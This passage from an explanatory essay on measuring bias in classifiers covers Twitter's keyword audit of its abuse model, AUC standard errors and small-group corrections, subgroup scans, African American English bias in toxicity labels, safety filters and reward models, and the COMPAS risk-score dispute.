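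Yee and colleagues then tested 33 keywords on new tweets from February to May 2022. The subgroup for a keyword was every tweet containing it. The new tweets matter because the model would not be expected to perform poorly again on a keyword that made the list by chance in 2021. For each keyword, they calculated the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs with 95% confidence intervals. They also tried the AEGs, but these added little because their intervals were so wide.

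### The results and an attempted repair

Twitter had trained the model on about 515,000 labelled tweets from two sources. About 387,000 came from a random sample weighted by views, and 2% of these were abusive. The other 128,000 were tweets that the existing model had scored highly or that users seemed likely to report, and 30% of these were abusive. Yee and colleagues think this sampling gave the model too many abusive tweets containing a given keyword and too few harmless ones, much as in the Wikipedia data.

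They tried a fix like Jigsaw's, adding about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained keywords related to identity, reclaimed speech, objections to abuse, countries or emphasis. For each keyword, they added half as many tweets as there were harmless tweets with that keyword already in the training data. They compared the two models across all the keywords using the gap between the highest and lowest AUC and a standard deviation adjusted for sampling error.

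| Measure | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, highest minus lowest | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| BPSN AUC, adjusted standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Subgroup AUC, highest minus lowest | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Subgroup AUC, adjusted standard deviation | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| BNSP AUC, highest minus lowest | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| BNSP AUC, adjusted standard deviation | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Overall AUC | 0.963 | 0.961 |
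| Overall area under the precision–recall curve | 0.657 | 0.645 |

(The paper labels the adjusted figures "var", but they must be standard deviations. A variance of 0.063 would mean a standard deviation of 0.25, which is impossible when the values span only 0.317.)

The worst keyword's BPSN AUC in the original model was at most 0.683, since the best cannot exceed 1. A harmless tweet containing that word therefore outscored an abusive tweet without it at least 31.7% of the time. The BNSP AUCs varied much less, so the keywords differed mainly in how prone they were to false positives, as expected from how the researchers had picked them.

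All six measures of disparity improved, and Yee and colleagues conclude that the repaired model is better, though they call the gains minimal. The BPSN results matter most here, and their standard deviation hardly changed. The gap between the highest and lowest fell by a sixth, but it depends on only two keywords. Overall performance also fell only slightly, with AUC down by 0.002 and the precision–recall area, which reflects how many flags are correct as the model catches more abuse, down by 0.012.

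The repair raised the BPSN AUC for some keywords and lowered it for others. The researchers found no significant correlation between these changes and the number of tweets added, the share that were abusive or several other characteristics of the data. Grouping the keywords into eight themes gave equally inconsistent results. The effect may have been weak because the training data already contained 89,050 harmless tweets from the high-scoring sample, the examples most likely to correct a false positive. Another possible reason is that nearly 8,000 of the added tweets were abusive, whereas almost all of Jigsaw's added texts were harmless.

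### The standard error of a group's AUC

Some of the variation may be sampling error, the difference between the result on one test set and the result from unlimited data. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose a subgroup has 30 harmless tweets, the background has 1,000 abusive ones and the BPSN AUC is 0.92. The bootstrap, which Yee and colleagues used, estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data:

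1. Draw 30 scores at random from the 30 harmless tweets, returning each one before the next draw. Some tweets will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 scores from the background's abusive tweets in the same way.
3. Calculate the BPSN AUC from these two samples.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the interval.

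A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 needs only the AUC, A, and the numbers of positives and negatives, n⁺ and n⁻:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n⁺ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n⁻ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n⁺n⁻)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A / (2 − A) and 2A² / (1 + A). In the example, Q₁ is 0.852, Q₂ is 0.882 and A² is 0.846, so

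SE² = (0.074 + 5.446 + 1.023) / 30,000 = 0.000218.

The standard error is 0.015, which gives an interval of about 0.89 to 0.95.

This is probably too optimistic. The approximations are exact when scores follow exponential distributions, in which most negatives are bunched near the bottom of the scale, so it matters little which 30 end up in the test set. But in a subgroup with an upward shift, the negatives may well not be bunched there. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the standard error is 0.024 and the interval is about 0.87 to 0.97. For a BNSP AUC, the formula's standard error is instead too large. With 30 subgroup positives and 1,000 background negatives, it gives 0.034, while the bell curves again give 0.024.

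A method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. For each subgroup negative, calculate the share of background positives that outscore it. The average of these shares is the BPSN AUC. Then, for each background positive, calculate the share of subgroup negatives that it outscores. Writing V⁻ and V⁺ for the variances of the two sets of shares,

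SE² = V⁻ / n⁻ + V⁺ / n⁺.

Suppose 98% of the background positives outscore each of 27 harmless tweets, but only 38% outscore each of three others. The AUC is 0.92, and the standard error is at least 0.033 because the result depends heavily on those three tweets. About 4% of bootstrap samples would include none of those three and give an AUC of 0.98.

Collecting more background tweets would hardly reduce the standard error. In the bell-curve case, the 30 harmless tweets account for 97% of the variance, and halving the standard error would take about 120 harmless tweets. The table applies the same bell-curve assumption to four of Twitter's keywords, with every AUC assumed to be 0.92 and only the error from the keyword's own tweets included.

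| Keyword | Abusive tweets | Harmless tweets | Standard error, BPSN AUC | Standard error, BNSP AUC | Standard error, subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| privileged | 24 | 55 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| lesbian | 24 | 141 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| gay | 234 | 1,119 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| women | 992 | 3,428 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A gap of 0.03 between the BNSP AUCs for "gay" and "women" would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference, but the same gap between "privileged" and "lesbian" would not be evidence of one. Yee and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting more test tweets for rare keywords.

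These figures understate the precision of comparing two models on the same tweets, because tweets that are unusually hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. DeLong's method accounts for this correlation. But none of these methods measures the variation between training runs, so Dixon and colleagues trained each of their models ten times.

DeLong's method and the bootstrap both fail when a small sample contains no errors. If all 30 harmless tweets score below every abusive one, every bootstrap sample has an AUC of 1 and the interval has zero width. Ferrara describes the same failure in comparisons of how often a classifier flags each group. If a small group has no flagged members, resampling cannot create any, and the interval is too narrow. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses ordinary intervals for large groups and Bayesian ones for small groups, and Ferrara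 recommends switching when any count is below 10. In the simplest Bayesian calculation, which initially treats every false positive rate as equally likely, 0 false positives among 30 harmless tweets gives a 95% interval from almost 0 to 11%. Neither work extends the method to AUCs.

### Why many small groups look unequal

Sampling error also distorts summaries of many groups, always by making the groups look more different than they are. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated a classifier that is right 80% of the time for everyone, tested on 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the best and worst groups typically differ by nearly 30 points. If the same people were in 10 groups of 500, the difference would be about 5 or 6 points. Anyone comparing the two results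 might conclude that the classifier was much less fair across the smaller groups, although it is equally accurate for everyone.

Lum and her colleagues, who also worked at Twitter, examined six common summaries of disparity between groups, including the highest-minus-lowest gap and the average distance from the mean. All six were too high on average. They count a deviation in either direction as disparity, so errors in individual groups do not cancel out.

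For the variance, they could calculate the excess exactly. If Yₖ is the measured performance of group k, σₖ its standard error and K the number of groups, then

expected variance of the Yₖ = true variance between groups + average of σₖ².

The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the measured variance and sets negative results to zero. In the simulation, both quantities are about 0.0032, so the corrected variance is roughly zero, as it should be. Statisticians have long used this correction when combining medical and other studies of different sizes.

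Putting an interval around the corrected figure requires a second correction. A bootstrap sample varies around the measured performance, which already varies around the true performance, so it contains sampling error twice. For a proportion with true value μ in a group of n people, the variance of a bootstrap result is

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²,

which is nearly double the original. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this larger amount from each bootstrap result. They tested how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

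| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal size, equal performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal size, unequal performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal size, unequal performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from US census data and compared its true positive rates across races and age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested definite disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The data are therefore not enough to determine whether the model treats the groups equally.

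The spread in Twitter's BPSN AUCs is too large to be mostly noise. The standard deviation between keywords was 0.063 after adjustment, while even "privileged" would have a standard error of only about 0.02 under the assumptions above. The change from 0.063 to 0.062, however, could be noise. Yee and colleagues gave no intervals for their summaries, because the double correction applies to proportions and nobody had worked out a version for AUCs. The single correction also assumes that errors in different groups are independent. Twitter's keywords share a background and sometimes a tweet, so their errors are positively correlated and the correction probably subtracts slightly too much.

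### Searching for groups nobody listed

Choosing keywords from the model's errors finds single words, so it would miss a problem that affects only a combination of characteristics, such as young women in one region. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presents Bias Scan, a method that searches for such groups. A group can be any combination of values, for instance "under 25 or over 60, female, any income". Even four characteristics with five values each give about 920,000 possible groups.

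Bias Scan compares the model's predicted probabilities pᵢ with the actual outcomes yᵢ, which are 0 or 1. It gives each group S a score for how much better the predictions would fit if one multiplied all the group's odds by a constant q:

F(S) = max over q of [log q × Σ yᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)]

The search improves one characteristic at a time while holding the others fixed. Because of a mathematical property of the score, the program can rank the values of that characteristic and skip most of their combinations. It continues until the score stops rising, then restarts from several random points because a single run may stop at a group that does not have the highest score.

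The highest score among so many groups will be large even for a perfect model. To allow for this, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes assuming every prediction is correct, and repeat the whole search on each simulated dataset. The p-value is the share of these searches whose highest score is at least as high as the one from the real data.

Zhang and Neill applied their scan to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, after adjusting its predictions for prior offences. The scan found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours at certain risk levels, whose predicted reoffending rate was 38% and actual rate was 21%. The p-value would have been roughly one in a million if the group had been chosen in advance, but it was 0.035 after allowing for the search. The risk levels were 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 out of 10, and this odd mix suggests that the scan partly fitted chance patterns.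 When Zhang and Neill checked groups from several datasets on data they had held back, the bias was in the same direction but smaller.

Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, calculated a score that is high enough to rule out chance. It depends on M, the number of distinct combinations of characteristics in the data. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is approximately

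0.202M + 0.86√M.

The score a group must reach is 28.8 with 100 combinations and about 1.4 for a single group chosen in advance. A group with the same error as the 202 women would need about 430 members to reach 28.8 and about 20 to reach 1.4. The formula is cautious by design, so simulation can detect somewhat smaller groups.

Bias Scan looks for wrong probabilities rather than score shifts. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, adapt it to error rates. To find groups with too many false positives, they keep only the cases whose true label is negative, treat each wrong flag as the outcome and use the average false positive rate as the prediction. A second scan does the same for true positives. An upward score shift should make the same group stand out in both scans. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) restricts the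 search to people within one protected class, which helps show whether a bias affects only some of them.

Testing even a short list of groups requires correcting for multiple tests. If Twitter's model had no bias and the 33 keywords were independent, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 82% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by 33, which makes each interval about 60% wider.

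Cherian and Candès (*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, 2023) offer two options with smaller drawbacks. To certify that a model performs adequately for every group, they bootstrap all the groups together and record the largest rescaled error in each sample, which accounts for overlaps between groups. To flag groups that may have a problem, they accept a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of flags that are false to, say, 10%. They argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. In the COMPAS data, this method flagged nearly every group of people under 25 as having a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average.

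These methods work on averages over individual items, such as false positive rates. They should also work approximately for the BPSN AUC when the background is large, because DeLong's method expresses this AUC as an average over the subgroup's negatives.

A full scan would be difficult on Twitter's data. The researchers had no demographic information, and if they used the 6,313 words in their vocabulary as characteristics, almost every tweet would be a distinct combination. The score needed to rule out chance would then grow about as fast as the amount of data. Screening words one at a time and testing the worst on new tweets doesn't examine combinations of words, but it leaves few enough groups for the test to detect bias.

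## African American English: when the labels are shifted too

The measures used so far rely on accurate labels, so they can miss a bias that the annotators share with the model. The best-known example is bias against African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. The subgroup here consists of texts in this dialect, whatever their topic.

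### Dialect and the label "offensive"

Twitter users rarely state their race on their accounts, so Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, inferred the dialect of each tweet from its words. They used a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations. Blodgett's team matched the locations to US census data, so the model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It gives each new tweet a probability of being in African American English and a probability of being in "white-aligned" English. Dialect is only a proxy for race, since many African Americans don't use African American English, or use it only sometimes, and some people who use it are not Black.

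Sap and colleagues applied the model to two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In the smaller one, with about 25,000 tweets, the probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the larger one, with about 100,000, it correlated with the label "abusive" at 0.35. They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets.

| Result on held-back tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
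|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly classified as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: wrongly classified as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

More false positives and fewer false negatives are what one would expect from an upward shift. But judged by accuracy alone, the first classifier would have seemed to work better for African American English. Its accuracy was high because the annotators had labelled nearly all of these tweets offensive. The classifier misclassified 5.7% of them overall and 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, so the non-offensive ones made up at most 5.7 / 46.3, or about 12%, of the tweets.

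Some of that imbalance comes from how researchers collected the tweets. They searched for terms from a hate speech list, which includes words that speakers of the dialect often use harmlessly. If annotators marked harmless tweets as offensive, the 46.3% is too low, because the test counted the classifier as correct when it did the same.

The classifiers also scored ordinary tweets differently by group. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In another collection, whose authors had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This difference is smaller, but measuring it does not require guessing anyone's dialect.

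Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found much the same in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), using classifiers trained on five datasets. They used Blodgett's model to select tweets by people who consistently wrote in one dialect, which gave them 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets as offensive, and 4.9% and 1.9% as hate speech.

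Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the difference could come from different base rates, a score shift or both. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of what each community considers offensive. Davidson and colleagues instead compared tweets containing the same keyword. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in "a", the same classifier labelled fewer black-aligned tweets as hate speech (57.8% against 64.5%) and more as offensive (41.8% against 34.7%). Together, the two labels covered more than 99% of these tweets in both groups.

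The disparity for this word therefore comes from how often people use it, which is fifteen times as often in the black-aligned tweets. This is still a concern, because African Americans typically use this form harmlessly. Either this word or the study's other keyword, a sexist insult, appears in about 4% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.7% of the white-aligned ones, so the two words could account for only roughly a quarter of the 13.8-point gap in flagged tweets.

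The bias has persisted since these early classifiers. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for posts in the two dialects and found a higher false positive rate for African American English at every threshold except the extremes. The median score for African American English posts was only about 0.05, so the false positives came from a minority of posts with much higher scores.

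### What annotators know about the speaker

To test whether the annotators contributed to the bias, Sap and colleagues had three groups of paid workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and its inferred dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The results below are for tweets in African American English.

| Workers who answered "yes" | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
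|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of "offensive to anyone", but only the author's likely race significantly reduced ratings of "offensive to me". The tweets' wording was the same, so some of the original "offensive" labels must have depended on the annotators not having this information.

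However, the instructions in the second and third conditions also said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples. Some workers may have followed this advice or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels can change by about ten percentage points, but it doesn't establish which set is correct. About three quarters of the workers were white, and asking speakers of the dialect would have tested this more directly.

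Information about the speaker can also make labels worse. Garg and colleagues warn in a survey that it may trigger an annotator's prejudices instead of providing useful context. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model trained on these annotators' labels would flag too much of what Black people write and too little of the abuse aimed at them.

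Researchers often pay little attention to who the annotators are. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled one of the five collections were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels. Using expert annotators may not prevent bias either. A classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

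### When the model and the annotators make the same mistake

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tweets in African American English, 100 toxic and 900 harmless. Of the harmless tweets, 300 contain an expression that outsiders mistake for an insult. As in the earlier worked example, every set of scores has a standard deviation of 1, and the background's negatives and positives have means of 0 and 4. The model gives the other 600 harmless tweets a mean score of 0, but it gives these 300 a mean of 4, the same as the toxic tweets. The annotators make the same mistake and label all 300 as toxic.

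The first two columns of results show how this model performs on the annotators' labels and on the true labels. The last column shows how a corrected model, which gives the 300 tweets a mean score of 0, performs on the annotators' labels.

| Measure | Biased model, annotators' labels | Biased model, true labels | Corrected model, annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
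| BPSN AUC | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Negative AEG | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Positive AEG | 0 | 0 | −0.37 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 2 | 2.3% | 34% | 2.3% |
| False negative rate at a threshold of 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 74% |

The biased model flags about a third of harmless tweets in the dialect, yet its BPSN AUC is nearly perfect and both AEGs are zero. The 300 tweets that should lower the BPSN AUC are missing from the subgroup's negatives because the annotators wrongly labeled them positive.

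Correcting the model makes its results worse. It seems to miss 74% of the toxic tweets in the dialect, and its low BNSP AUC and negative positive-label gap suggest a downward shift. An engineer who trusted the labels would keep the biased model. If the annotators' mistakes had been unrelated to the biased model's, they would have lowered its results and might have prompted someone to check the labels.

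Adding more data with labels from the same annotators would not solve this. Jigsaw's repair of its Wikipedia model worked because the added texts were harmless and were labeled as harmless. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried two kinds of automatic repair on the larger of the two tweet collections. One discourages a model from relying on features such as dialect, and the other removes training examples that are suspiciously easy to classify. The resulting models still flagged a disproportionate share of tweets in African American English.

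Zhou and colleagues had more success when they changed the labels. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. A model trained on the new labels associated African American English less with toxicity. They present this only as a demonstration, since a rewrite that leaves out a real insult would produce a wrong label.

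### Swapping an identity term

Comparing two versions of a message can also test a model without labels. If the two versions should be equally toxic, one can measure how much the score changes without knowing how toxic they are. In the worked example, rewriting the 1,000 tweets in white-aligned English would lower the scores of the 300 misunderstood ones by about 4 and leave the others unchanged. The average score would fall by about 1.2, showing a bias that is hidden when the scores are compared with the labels.

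Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed a test of this kind for identity terms, which they call counterfactual token fairness. They replace each term in a comment x with other terms from a list. If Φ(x) is the set of altered comments and f gives the model's score, the gap for the comment is

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x).

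A toxicity model trained on Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The average gap was 0.14 for short, non-toxic comments from another forum. Like the equality differences, this gap does not show whether a term raises or lowers the score, so detecting a score shift also requires the average signed change for each term.

Swapping the group named in a comment can change whether the comment is toxic. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good model should score them differently. To account for this, Garg, Perot and colleagues test non-toxic comments separately. They reason that a comment attacking one group through a stereotype often stops being toxic when the group changes, whereas most swaps in a harmless comment leave it harmless. But identifying the non-toxic comments again requires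 annotators' labels. They also use template sentences in which the rest of the sentence determines the toxicity, though these are less realistic.

Swaps can also produce nonsense. The researchers partly avoid this by testing only comments of at most ten words, where a swap is more likely to make sense.

Scores can be equal across groups and still be wrong. One repaired model replaced every identity term on its training list with the same marker, so swapping those terms could not change its scores. It gave the statements about gay people and straight people the same score, 0.61, and would have flagged both at a threshold of 0.5. Another method adds a penalty during training when a comment and its altered versions get different scores. With a strong penalty, both statements scored 0.14.

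The penalty also made the model miss more toxic comments. On test comments containing identity terms, it missed 83 that the original model had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, swapping the identity term for another would have changed whether the comment was toxic, so the model had learned to ignore a word that affected the correct label. For identity terms left out of training, the penalty reduced the gap only from 0.091 to 0.076.

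### Rewriting a message in another dialect

Dialect tests replace more than one word, so the meaning has more chances to change. Researchers commonly create matched pairs in one of three ways: people who know both dialects rewrite real messages, a program applies grammatical and spelling rules, or a language model translates the messages. Human rewriting is the most trustworthy but slow, so most large tests use one of the other two.

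Even careful rules can produce odd sentences. For one set of spelling rules, linguistics students who speak African American English rated the resulting sentences 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A model might therefore react to strange text in general instead of to the dialect.

One can test this by comparing the dialect version with a version that is strange in another way. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) used standard German text with about half the words randomly altered. The models associated negative traits more strongly with dialect than with the altered text, for every trait tested except friendliness. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that language models' accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 3.1 percentage points when the problems were in African American English, but by at most 1.2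 points when they contained random errors or were translated into other languages.

### Safety filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used matched pairs to test filters that block harmful requests to image generators. GPT-5.4 translated 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard English into five other dialects. Each translation kept its original's label, so no annotator's reaction to the dialect could affect the labels.

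| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged, standard English | Harmful prompts flagged, African American English | Harmless prompts flagged, standard English | Harmless prompts flagged, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 88.1% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% | 52.4% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.0% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The dialect raised scores from NSFW-T, an open-source filter, almost equally for harmful and harmless prompts, by an average of 0.13 and 0.14 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. LatentGuard's scores also rose for both. Kim and colleagues describe the extra harmful prompts it flagged as "over-flagging", but these flags are correct. The shift is a problem for harmless prompts, because higher scores make them more likely to be wrongly flagged. Scores from OpenAI's service fell slightly, and it missed more harmful prompts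 in the dialect.

To test whether the filters were reacting to unusual text, the researchers added typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the translations did, according to an automated similarity measure. The typos hardly changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged, so they can't explain its 16.8-point increase. For LatentGuard, typos produced 3.1 points of the 4.3-point increase. They also accounted for more than a third of the drop in how many harmful prompts OpenAI's service detected.

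The translations are the weakest part of the study, because no native speakers wrote or checked them. In one example, a harmless prompt about a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became one about a "sick jump trick and stuff", and its NSFW-T score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The word "sick" may have contributed to the increase. False positives increased most for Chicano English, by 28 points. Its harmless translations had a similarity of only 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between two different standard prompts from the same category.

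Kim and colleagues answer that they had another language model translate everything back into standard English, and that automated scores for toxicity and meaning barely changed. This is some evidence that the first translation preserved the meaning, but the second model could also have cleaned up the text and removed whatever the first had added.

They also trained their own filter. When the training data contained only standard English, the filter's false positive rates in the other dialects differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in those dialects, the difference was about 0.1 points. Closing this gap may well be harder in practice, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from two different collections, which probably made them easy to tell apart, and the filter's training and test prompts came from the same translator.

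### Reward models

Developers also use scores to train language models. A reward model scores each answer for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from annotators' choices between pairs of answers, so it can learn their prejudices too.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark. Each prompt had a preferred answer and a rejected one, and a model was correct if it scored the preferred answer higher. The researchers then used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and repeated the test, assuming that the translation would not change which answer was better.

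All 17 models were worse at separating good answers from bad ones in African American English than in standard English. Their accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the number when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in standard English. When the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the number higher.

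Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects to look for a shift. Every model scored the standard version higher on average, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But the result did not hold for 2,365 pairs in which people had rewritten real tweets and other texts. On these, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written pairs had no prompts and did not resemble the answers that reward models usually score, so they are not a perfect check. Still, the disagreement means some of the apparent shift may come from the translation rules.

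A shift matters less here than in moderation if it affects every candidate answer equally. Training favours the better-scoring answers to a given prompt, so subtracting one point from all of them doesn't change which ones it favours. The shift does harm when the candidates are in different dialects. Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave higher scores to answers in standard English, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training with these scores would make a language model less likely to reply in the user's dialect. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

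Yang's results for ten reward models are less one-sided. Yang changed the dialect of a reasoning problem but kept the answer the same. Eight models gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning problems. The two studies are compatible, because the dialect of the answer may affect a reward model's score more than the dialect of the question.

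*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models showed a stronger bias when they judged texts in two dialects together than when they judged them one at a time. A test that scores each version separately could therefore underestimate the bias of a model that developers use to choose between two answers.

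## Criminal risk scores: a shift in scores that are calibrated

Doubts about the labels made it hard to measure any shift in a model's scores for African American English. In the dispute over criminal risk scores, both sides accept that one group's scores are higher but disagree about what this means. When two groups have different base rates, even accurate scores are usually higher in the group with the higher base rate, among both positives and negatives.

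The best-known case is COMPAS, which Zhang and Neill scanned for groups with wrong predictions. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), sells it to help courts judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and software converts their answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A positive example is someone who reoffends, although the records show only whether police arrested the person again.

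### Two judgments of the same scores

The dispute began in 2016 with a ProPublica investigation, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those of the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high score as a positive prediction. The table covers the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants for whom they had two years of records.

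| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those with medium or high scores | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Did not reoffend, among those with low scores | 65.0% | 71.2% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The choice of threshold does not explain the gap, because when the reporters counted only high scores as positive predictions, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times the rate for white defendants, a higher ratio than before.

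Northpointe replied that error rates were the wrong test. It said that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, and that the scores ranked people about equally well within each group. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. COMPAS correctly ranked the risks of two randomly chosen defendants 62.3% of the time when both were Black and 62.5% when both were white. Kleinberg and colleagues recount that later analyses found the scores equally well calibrated for both groups.

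The calibration is only approximate. Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants in every risk category, so Black defendants' scores were, if anything, slightly too low when compared with later arrests. Part of this difference may arise because the categories are broad. "Medium or high" covers scores from 5 to 10, and Black defendants were more often near the top of that range.

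*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in the cut-off date that left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the last two rows of the table, which Northpointe's defence relies on. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates because they do not depend on the base rate.

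### Comparing people across groups

Northpointe's argument about ranking has a gap that the earlier sections make familiar. An AUC within each group cannot detect a shift between groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure for this purpose, the "cross-AUC" or xAUC. For groups a and b, it is

xAUC(a, b) = P(a random positive from group a outscores a random negative from group b).

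They used it to test their own risk score, which they trained by logistic regression on data about 6,167 Broward defendants. They used their own score because they wanted a finer scale than COMPAS's, which runs from 1 to 10.

Their paper labels people who did not reoffend as positive, so a high score means low risk. Reversing both the labels and the scores puts the results in the terms used here without changing their values, because every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered.

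| Pair in which the reoffender has the higher risk score | Probability | Name of the measure, with Black defendants as the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Black reoffender, Black non-reoffender | 0.737 | Subgroup AUC |
| White reoffender, white non-reoffender | 0.701 | AUC within the background |
| White reoffender, Black non-reoffender | 0.604 | BPSN AUC |
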